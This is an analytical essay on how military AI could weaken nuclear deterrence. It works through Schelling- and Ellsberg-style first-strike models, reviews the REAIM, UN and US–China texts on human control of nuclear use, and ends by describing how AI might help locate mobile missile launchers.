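# How military AI could destabilise deterrence, and what non-binding declarations leave out

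## What strategic stability is, and how a new weapon can weaken it

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when American analysts worried that a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles before they left the ground. Military artificial intelligence (AI) has revived that worry. Software that finds missile launchers faster, or that shortens the time leaders have to decide, could change how safe a government feels if it waits. Governments have responded mostly with non-binding texts, including those from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Some states have also made a human control pledge, a political statement that a human, not a machine, will decide on nuclear use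 or on major military action. Whether such texts address the danger depends on what would make a nuclear power strike first.

People who use the term "strategic stability" have never agreed on a definition, as James Acton complained in a 2013 piece for the Carnegie Endowment. Acton cited Edward Warner, a US representative at the New START arms control talks, who had counted three broad uses. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something close to this in June 1990. Their joint statement defined stability as a lack of incentives for a nuclear strike and promised to make forces more survivable (Troitskiy, 2021). PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a comparison of national interpretations, also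 starts from Warner's version. The narrow definition is useful because, under one that covered the whole relationship between great powers, almost any new weapon would count as destabilising.

### Why retaliation has to survive

In deterrence by retaliation, a state holds back from attacking because it expects an unbearable reply. This depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks threaten that ability because they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, rather than its cities.

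In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) compared two nuclear powers to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first lives, so both are quick to draw. If each were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. On this view, a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Schelling accepted the uncomfortable implication that a weapon able only to kill civilians is defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, while a weapon that can hit missiles and bombers in their bases tempts its owner to do so.

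The same book uses some arithmetic to show how far this departs from ordinary ideas of disarmament. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire about 200 to reduce the force to 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it owns 800, about 2,400. Higher numbers on both sides can therefore make a surprise attack harder, and a build-up that looks bad for arms-race stability may be good for crisis stability. But better accuracy or tracking can undo this protection. If each attacking missile had a nine-in-ten chance instead, 800 of them would cut a force of 800 to about 80.

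### Escalation, first strikes and provocation

A nuclear war is more likely to begin through the escalation of an existing conflict than as a sudden attack. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. Escalation is deliberate when a state crosses the line on purpose, to win, to avoid losing or to send a signal. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. It is accidental when it results from something nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack.

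Accidental and inadvertent escalation need different remedies. Training, testing and discipline reduce accidents, but they do little about inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon works as designed and the commander gives a lawful order, yet the enemy's commanders see something they cannot ignore. To reduce that risk, RAND recommends that each side learn the other's thresholds for escalation and make its own clear. Confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps such as hotlines or notifications meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, can help.

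A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to attack. It strikes preventively to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, when it does not think an attack is imminent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes the two by motive, with a pre-emptive attacker wanting to strike first rather than second and a preventive attacker wanting to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard examples are Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt for pre-emption and Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility for prevention.

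Finally, a provocation is any act or deployment that a rival could reasonably interpret as an attack or preparation for one, whatever its intent. A flight of drones near a missile base can be a provocation even if they are only collecting weather data.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling had set out the central problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of the book. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a motive to fire in self-defense, and that motive gives the other a reason to fire.

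Schelling's own analysis did not bear out the story's suggestion that fears feed on each other until somebody fires. He scored peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, falling victim to one at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. He also gave each side a known probability of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or error. If that probability is 0.2 for both, a decision to wait is worth 0.64 and a decision to attack 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The better choice switches at 0.5. Below that, two calculating players who know the numbers have no further reason to fear each other, and thinking about what the other thinks does not give them one.

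Fear does compound under two other conditions. One is nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes more as the burglar's does, a shot becomes more likely. The other is an imperfect warning system, which can have this effect even if nobody is nervous. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing the first error makes the second more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" after a false alarm. Its rival sees this, has more to fear, and lowers its own standard of evidence, so the danger rises even though both are behaving rationally.

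### A threshold for striking first

How sure of an enemy attack would a government have to be before it preferred to attack first? Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the answer the "critical risk". A simple version runs as follows. A state loses F if it strikes first, S if its rival strikes first, and nothing if there is no war. It puts the probability of a rival attack at q. Striking first costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability q and otherwise nothing, so on average it costs q × S. Striking first is the smaller loss when

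q > F / S.

Suppose F = 80 and S = 100, in arbitrary units. War is terrible either way, and going first helps only a little. The threshold is 0.8, so leaders would have to think an attack at least 80% likely before striking first. Now suppose a new technology lets the state destroy most of its rival's missiles before launch. Fewer warheads would hit it in return, so F falls to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 0.5 would previously have waited but would now have reason to strike, even though nobody's intentions have changed. Even 0.3 is a very high estimate by peacetime standards, so the loss of stability might not show until a crisis raised q.

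The rival can make the same calculation. Suppose, crudely, that it has no idea how worried the first state is, and treats every value of that state's q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Before the new technology, the rival would put the chance of an attack at 0.2, because the first state would attack only if its q were above 0.8. Afterwards, it would put the chance at 0.7. Being struck first would also be worse for the rival, because the technology would leave it with less force to retaliate or bargain with. If the rival's S rises from 100 to 120 while its F stays at 80, its own threshold drops from 0.8 to about 0.67, just below its new estimate of 0.7. The rival now has a reason to strike first, even though it acquired nothing, and once the first state works this out, its own q rises to 1.

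Ellsberg's example was a plan to strengthen deterrence by placing American medium-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them, but they would do great damage in an American first strike. They would therefore raise the Soviet S, lower the American F and give Moscow more reason to expect an attack.

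RAND analysts later applied the same comparison to whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. Kent and Thaler (1990) extended the method to nationwide missile defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and found that such defences generally eroded stability. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few enemy missiles that survive a first strike, which makes striking first less dangerous for the country that has the defence.

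### What the model leaves out

The zero for peace is the most questionable number in the model. Ellsberg noted that losses in a limited war, failing alliances or an uprising at home could make continued peace look worse. If a state expects to lose N even without a nuclear war, the threshold becomes (F − N) / (S − N). With F = 80, S = 100 and N = 50, it is 0.6 instead of 0.8. If N reaches F, the threshold is zero, and the state prefers to strike even when certain that its rival plans no attack. This is the preventive motive, and it can arise without any change in missiles or sensors.

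Leaders also act on their estimates of F, S and q, and misperception can make all three estimates badly wrong. Governments don't decide as a single person would, either. Schelling observed that a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, locate the risk in accidents, in leaders' self-control and in their control of others, and q could cover all of these only if it were interpreted very broadly. The norm against nuclear use also matters. In a 1980 preface, Schelling was thankful that nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki, and a leader who feels bound by that record may wait well past the threshold. The norm could be treated as an addition to F, but nobody knows how large it would be.

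Some strategists have rejected this approach to counterforce. *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (Builder, 1978) argued that the United States needed a credible and advantageous first-strike capability because of its position in conventional forces, and that this capability would deter conflict. Ellsberg had already objected that this kind of deterrence works against the effort to deter a surprise nuclear attack. Both claims could be true, because a low F might discourage an invasion and still make a crisis more dangerous once one had begun. The model covers only the second effect, and Ellsberg himself wrote that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions".

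### How AI could change the numbers

Four military uses of AI can affect F, S and q. Intelligence analysis software sorts satellite images, signals and other sensor data to find and follow targets. Decision support systems gather and sort information or recommend actions, but leave the decision to a person. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The fourth use is in nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI seems so far to do only support work there, such as maintenance and monitoring, according to an account of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2026 yearbook in The News' *Nuclear disarmament era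 in reverse* (2026).

AI lowers F if it helps a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the mere impression of such a capability might undermine deterrence. The model supports this, because the rival's q depends on what it believes about the other side's F, so a false belief does as much harm as a true one. A false belief would also be hard to correct, since a state cannot easily prove that its software cannot find a submarine.

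Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the possibility that autonomous weapons could disable command posts and communications before anyone orders a reply, which would increase S. If F is 80 and S rises to 160, the threshold falls to 0.5. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory consider AI-assisted breakthroughs that would stop the United States from responding to an attack at all. They propose preparing many different means of retaliation, but concede that this could start a destabilising arms race.

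Military AI can raise q in more ways, most of them outside nuclear forces. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) warns that conventional uses of AI may shorten the time for decisions and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. A sudden fear often fades once somebody checks the facts, but if leaders must act within minutes, a brief spike in q can lead them to act when previously only a lasting rise could. False alarms and provocations by autonomous systems also raise q directly. Competition adds to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes the concern that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and might end with governments delegating launch decisions to AI.

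None of these quantities has to move in the dangerous direction. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) attributes both better strategic warning and new vulnerabilities to AI. A system that distinguished bombers from seagulls more reliably could spare both sides some false alarms. Schelling thought the richer side might even benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

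## What the declarations of 2023 to 2026 say about escalation and nuclear weapons

To avoid frightening a nuclear-armed rival, a government would have to consider whether its own new systems increase how much the rival would lose by being struck first, or how likely the rival thinks an attack is. The texts on military AI that governments have adopted since 2023 mostly deal with other matters: international humanitarian law (the rules of war, including those that protect civilians), the testing of systems, and human responsibility for using them. Three of the four main texts do name escalation as a risk, and one has a clause on nuclear weapons. But no clause in any of them calls for a state to hold back a particular system because of what a rival might fear from it.

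### The Political Declaration and its lost nuclear clause

The United States wrote the first of these declarations and released it on 16 February 2023 at the REAIM summit in The Hague. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported that, in one guideline, the State Department wanted states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. This guideline came second in the list printed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

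The word "informing" extended the guideline beyond launch orders, which execute a decision, to the information used to make one, such as a radar track that an officer passes up to a president. Read strictly, the guideline would have required a person to be involved wherever software helped to produce a nuclear warning.

The final version of November 2023 has no such guideline. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* consists of ten measures, lettered A to J, and does not contain the words "nuclear" or "escalation". It is unclear why the drafters removed the clause. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, commented on the final text paragraph by paragraph but did not mention the change, although Steene had helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon.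 The United States probably still supported the principle, since it endorsed nearly the same sentence in Seoul ten months later.

Nuclear systems still fall under the declaration's general measures. Steene and Jenks read "military AI capabilities" broadly enough to include payroll software as well as programs that combine intelligence data, and nothing in the declaration exempts nuclear warning software. A state that followed these measures would test such software rigorously (measure I), have senior officials oversee it (C) and train its users to resist automation bias (G). These steps should make accidental escalation less likely.

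Measure J, which comes closest to addressing inadvertent escalation, calls for states to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the measure is about failures, and a surveillance drone that follows its planned route past a rival's missile base has not failed. Its operators would have no reason to switch it off. The declaration would also give the rival little reassurance, because Measure F calls for software that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and Steene and Jenks make clear that it gives outsiders no such access.

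In a fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, American officials argued that AI could help prevent escalation because better and faster information would lead to better decisions. That may be right, for the same reason that Schelling considered paying for an enemy's warning system. But the officials also listed preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI among the declaration's goals. By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

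### The Hague Call to Action

The Hague summit also produced the REAIM Call to Action (2023). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states backed it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. No later REAIM text has had the backing of both China and the United States.

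The endorsers do not mention nuclear weapons, and they mention escalation only once, in the preamble's list of worldwide concerns about military AI, which includes "the risk of unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force". None of the 25 numbered paragraphs addresses that risk. The preamble also includes the general principle that militaries should use AI in a way that does not undermine "international security, stability and accountability", but the endorsers do not explain how to apply it. In paragraph 1 they acknowledge that the rapid adoption of AI may affect international security and stability, and in paragraph 22 they invite academics and think tanks to suggest solutions.

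Only the eighth paragraph is about military competition. The endorsers recognise that a state that adopts AI too late may be at a disadvantage, and that a state that adopts it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. They do not consider that a state could adopt a system at the right time, after thorough testing, and alarm its neighbour because the system works. If anything, the paragraph gives governments a reason to hurry, which is bad for the arms-race part of strategic stability.

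Paragraph 12 says that human oversight should take account of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This is a sensible warning against putting a person nominally in charge of a process too fast to follow. But it does not give that person more time, and a government whose rival can strike within minutes cannot create that time on its own.

### The Seoul Blueprint

The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), better known as the Blueprint for Action. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) counted 61 states as supporters. The United States was one of them. Fortune (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign.

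This is the REAIM text most relevant to strategic stability. In paragraph 3, its endorsers recognise "risks of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict". They trace the risks of military AI partly to design flaws, biased data and misuse, and partly to how AI applications interact with "the complex dynamics of global and regional conflicts and stability". The second source is close to inadvertent escalation, in which the opponent reacts even though every system works.

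Paragraph 1 of the Blueprint says states should develop and use military AI in a way that "maintains and does not undermine international peace, security and stability", extending the principle from The Hague to development as well as use. Taken literally, this could limit deployment, because a state would break the commitment by fielding software that put a rival's ability to retaliate at risk. But the Blueprint gives no test for when stability suffers and names nobody to apply one. The state with the new software would call it a contribution to deterrence, the rival would call it preparation for a first strike, and both could cite paragraph 1. Paragraph 12 favours the first state, because it protects research, development and innovation from being hampered by efforts on responsible AI.

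The priorities are also odd if the concern is first-strike incentives. Paragraph 4 singles out five uses: AI-enabled weapons, decision support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Surveillance isn't among them, although software that finds missile launchers could do more than most weapons to make striking first less risky. Paragraph 2 lists better "situational awareness" among the benefits, which it is for the side that has it.

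The nuclear clause, at the end of paragraph 5, revives the American guideline of February 2023. The endorsers call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They add that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Because the clause keeps the word "informing", it covers the warnings and analysis behind a launch order as well as the order itself. It does not specify how much involvement is enough. An officer who approves every alert within seconds is involved, but may be approving them because of automation bias.

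Even read strictly, the clause covers only how a state decides to use its own nuclear weapons, whereas much of the pressure to strike first comes from its fears about a rival's forces. Suppose that two nuclear powers follow the clause to the letter, and one learns to track the other's submarines. Humans still make every decision on both sides, but the state whose submarines can be tracked now has a reason to use its missiles before it loses them.

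### A Coruña's Pathways to Action

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the Pathways to Action of REAIM, was meant to turn principles into practice. In paragraph 7, the endorsers refer back to The Hague and Seoul and say they are "convinced that the time has come" for steps towards doing so. A reader might therefore expect the document to include a procedure for keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, or for judging whether a system undermines stability.

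The document contains neither. The word "nuclear" does not occur in its 28 paragraphs, though paragraph 11 lists "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Artificial Superintelligence" as advances that may outpace the methods for checking military systems. The Global Commission on military AI, set up by the Hague summit, had recommended in September 2025 that states make a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. In paragraph 4 the endorsers take note of the commission's report. They left out three of its five core recommendations, including the nuclear one, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

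Paragraph 1 names "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" as risks on which states need a better shared understanding. Paragraph 14 says that before deploying an AI-enabled system, states should consider assessing its "specific legal, humanitarian and operational risks", but does not name escalation among them. A generous reader could count escalation as an operational risk. But the same paragraph calls for updates when the "threat landscapes evolve", so it is concerned with the threats a state faces and leaves out the threat that the state's new system poses to others.

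That list could easily have included risks to stability. An official would then have had to ask, before deployment, how a neighbour would interpret the system and how it might respond. The answer would not have bound anyone, but there would at least have been a record of the question.

Paragraph 23 is more useful. It covers voluntary confidence-building measures against "misunderstanding, miscalculation, and unintended escalation", some of which could help rivals learn each other's thresholds, as RAND recommended in 2008. States might share national policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review (23a), hold joint seminars and table-top exercises (23b), or visit each other's facilities where national security permits (23c). The list does not include sharing what they deploy or where, so a government worried about its missile force would learn about a rival's legal reviews but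 not its deployments.

The last item, 23d, bears most directly on a crisis: "Considering crisis-communication arrangements to reduce risks of potential unintended escalation." A telephone line might well keep a state from mistaking a stray drone for the start of an attack. However, a state can satisfy 23d by considering such a line and deciding against it.

Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the document on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later RSIS counted 40, and a later list on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' web page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear powers on that list. The document is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

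### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly took up military AI after the REAIM summits had begun. Its first resolution on the subject was 79/239 of 24 December 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the summits, sponsored the resolution. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

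*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, received 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. The risks they raised included shorter times for targeting decisions, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Guterres also urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. States identified eleven priorities for future talks, including humanitarian law, definitions, data governance, confidence-building measures and help for developing countries, but the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence was not among them.

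On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had supported the 2024 resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution's main practical result was to schedule three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom were among its co-sponsors.

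A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to affirm that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

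The preamble to 80/23 explains more fully than any REAIM text how AI could contribute to nuclear use. AI could distort the information that decision-makers see and shorten the time they have to respond. Malfunctions, intrusions and automation bias could produce misleading outputs. The result could be accidental, unintended or unauthorised use. In the previous section's model, these risks affect q, because a false or hurried warning raises a leader's estimate that an attack is coming. They do not involve F or S. The Assembly did not address the danger that one state's conventional AI systems might threaten another's missiles or command posts, which could arise even if no nuclear power used AI in its own command system.

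Mexico proposed the resolution, which passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the eight have nuclear weapons. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, as RSIS (2026) observed.

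The British and French votes look strange because the resolution's preamble takes note of their policy of human control, in almost the same words the Americans used in February 2023. Klare connects the American vote with the general dislike of international rules for AI, and RSIS attributes the overall pattern to nuclear powers' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. The resolution's wording may provide a narrower reason. Britain and France promise human control over actions critical to a nuclear decision, while the resolution demands it over entire command and communications systems. Its three main paragraphs also apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers rarely like attached to practical commitments. A government could intend to keep humans in control and still object to either point.

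The resolution put the subject on the agenda again for the Assembly's 2026 session.

### Autonomous weapons and the limits of humanitarian law

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group there had until the end of 2026 to draw up, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement. As Bruun and colleagues explain, many states favour two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking humanitarian law, and the second would restrict the rest. Most states also accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but disagree on whether the law already requires it.

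Progress has been slow, and some arguments have been over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted to drop it because a weapon that wrecks a radar without killing anyone might otherwise escape the rules. The dispute matters for crisis stability, perhaps more than its participants intended, because blinding a radar may kill nobody and still look like the start of a nuclear attack.

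In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an agreement. That December, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/57, which called for the expert group to finish its work. The United States and Russia voted no, and China abstained. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

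The convention's review conference in November 2026 then produced a compromise. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russian opposition had weakened the agreement, which included a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. CNA (2026), under the same headline, named both the United States and Russia among the opponents and reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

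A successful agreement that kept humans in control of weapons should help crisis stability by preventing some attacks that nobody ordered. Beyond that, humanitarian law is a poor guide to crisis stability, because it judges weapons largely by the harm they do to civilians. A missile launcher in a forest and a submarine at sea are military targets, so an accurate weapon that could destroy either of them, far from any town, might easily pass a legal review.

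Schelling ranked weapons in almost the opposite order to the laws of war, with those that can hit missiles in their bases as the most dangerous. Nobody would want to base those laws on his ranking, but it explains how conscientious lawyers could approve the systems that a rival has most reason to fear. This applies equally to the legal reviews in the Political Declaration (measure B) and the Pathways to Action (paragraph 16).

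### The pledges of human control

The United States and China have gone outside these forums twice. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in words that resolution 80/23 later quoted. China had declined to sign the Seoul Blueprint two months earlier. The pledge is narrower than the Blueprint's nuclear clause because it covers only the decision and leaves out the actions that inform it. Software could therefore find the target, raise the alarm and recommend a response, provided that a human decided.

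Donald Trump and Xi made a second pledge in Shenzhen in November 2026. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (Bessent used "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.) Later in the interview he described the pledge differently, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

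This goes well beyond the 2024 pledge in one way, because it extends to conventional war, where many provocations would occur, but it is also much vaguer. Bessent's first formula covers any military decision, while the second covers only the launch of a major operation. Under the second, a human could approve a campaign and then leave software to choose its targets.

"Major" is even harder to define. The launch of a nuclear missile must surely count, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and an invasion presumably counts too. It is less clear whether the word covers a cyberattack on an early-warning satellite, or a group of drones that follows a missile submarine for a week. Neither need kill anyone, and a commander might regard both as routine, but the government that owns the satellite or the submarine could see either as preparation for a first strike. If each side decides for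 itself what is major, the pledge will be weakest when the two sides see the same act differently, which is what happens in inadvertent escalation.

If both sides kept such pledges and believed each other, the pledges would remove one reason for fear, that the rival's machines might attack without orders. This might not be enough to prevent a first strike. In the earlier example, the leaders put the chance of an attack at 0.5, and better targeting had cut their threshold to 0.3. Suppose that 0.1 of their 0.5 came from fear of the rival's machines. A pledge that they trusted completely would reduce their estimate to 0.4, which is a real improvement but still above the threshold.

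The pledges are also hard to believe, because none includes a way to verify compliance. A missile silo is visible from space, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a human or a program made a decision, or whether the human who made it did more than press a key.

The latest call for human control came on 4 December 2026, at the end of a week-long review conference for the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The treaty's 75 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons, urged all nuclear-armed countries to keep theirs under human control. They also warned about AI in early-warning, command and communications systems, as Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

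### A system that could pass every clause

A nuclear power could take every one of these texts seriously while building software to find a rival's mobile missiles in satellite images. Its lawyers would review the system and approve it, since missile launchers are military targets. Engineers would test it for years, operators would learn its limits, a senior official would oversee it, auditors could trace each output, and a human would have to authorise any strike. AI would have no part in the state's own nuclear decisions. The software would still weaken the rival's ability to retaliate and give both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis.

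The careful testing might even make matters worse, because a rival can discount an unreliable tracking system but has to plan around one that works. Reliability also helps, since fewer false alarms mean fewer sudden rises in q, and a state that trusts its sensors may feel able to wait. Which effect is larger will depend on the system, and the texts have no procedure that would lead a government to find out.

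One possible exception is the general principle, in both the Call to Action and the Seoul Blueprint, that military AI should not undermine stability. This principle arguably forbids the deployment in the example, but no state is likely to apply it to itself without being told what it means.

Governments can name the problem of first-strike incentives in a non-binding text, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their joint statement of June 1990. No comparable text exists for military AI. It may be too much to expect one from a summit at which most participants have no nuclear weapons, because a state without missiles of its own can promise little about such incentives.

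The table lists the main texts and pledges. "Force posture" means the number, location and readiness of a state's forces. The table omits Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 because they mainly set up consultations, and the autonomous weapons talks because they have not yet produced agreed rules. The entries for the Shenzhen pledge and the call by parties to the ban treaty are based on press reports.

| Text | Date | Support | Nuclear use | Escalation | First-strike incentives | Force posture |
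|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised November 2023 | 47 states by late November 2023 | In the February version only | Not in the final version | Not in the final version | Not in the final version |
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | 57 states, including the US and China | No | Named in the preamble | No | Only a general commitment not to undermine stability |
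| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | 61 states, including the US but not China | Human control and involvement, including in actions that inform a decision | Named as a risk | Only indirectly, as a lower threshold of conflict | Only a general commitment not to undermine stability |
| Biden–Xi pledge | November 2024 | US and China | Human control over the decision | No | No | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions; no nuclear-armed state in favour | Human control and oversight of command systems | Accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use | No, though it mentions shorter response times | No |
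| REAIM Pathways to Action | February 2026 | 45 states on the Spanish list; not the US or China | No | Named as a risk; voluntary confidence-building measures | No | No |
| Trump–Xi pledge, as Bessent described it | November 2026 | US and China | Only if it counts as a "major" action | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Ban treaty parties' call | December 2026 | 75 parties, none nuclear-armed | Human control of nuclear weapons | Warning that AI could raise nuclear risks | None reported | Call to end reliance on nuclear weapons; no limit on AI systems reported |

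## Finding and destroying nuclear forces: mobile missiles, submarines and bombers

A nuclear power can protect its weapons from a first strike by hardening them, hiding them or owning so many that some will survive. Better accuracy has already undermined hardening. According to a Belfer Center brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a concrete missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, as the brief is titled, attributes the increase to better navigation and guidance. AI can add little to the threat against silos because adversaries already know where they are.

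Mobile weapons are easy to destroy but hard to find. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was making them easier to find, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI was unlikely to end mutual assured destruction, the condition in which both sides can retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They explained their reasons at length in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

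### From sensor data to a strike

In the search for hidden missile launchers, radar satellites can take images through cloud and darkness, optical satellites take sharper pictures by day, and aircraft and ground stations pick up radio signals. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can process, so AI might find launchers in data the country already has.

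Software first has to align the sensor data by place and time, a step known as fusion. A radar echo or a burst of radio traffic means little by itself, but if both come from the same forest clearing, and a truck of the right length took the road towards it the evening before, an analyst has a candidate launcher. A program trained on pictures of launchers can score thousands of such candidates and pass the most likely to a person, or direct another satellite to look more closely. If a candidate still looks like a launcher after these checks, the system cues a strike by sending the coordinates to a weapon and updating them until it arrives.

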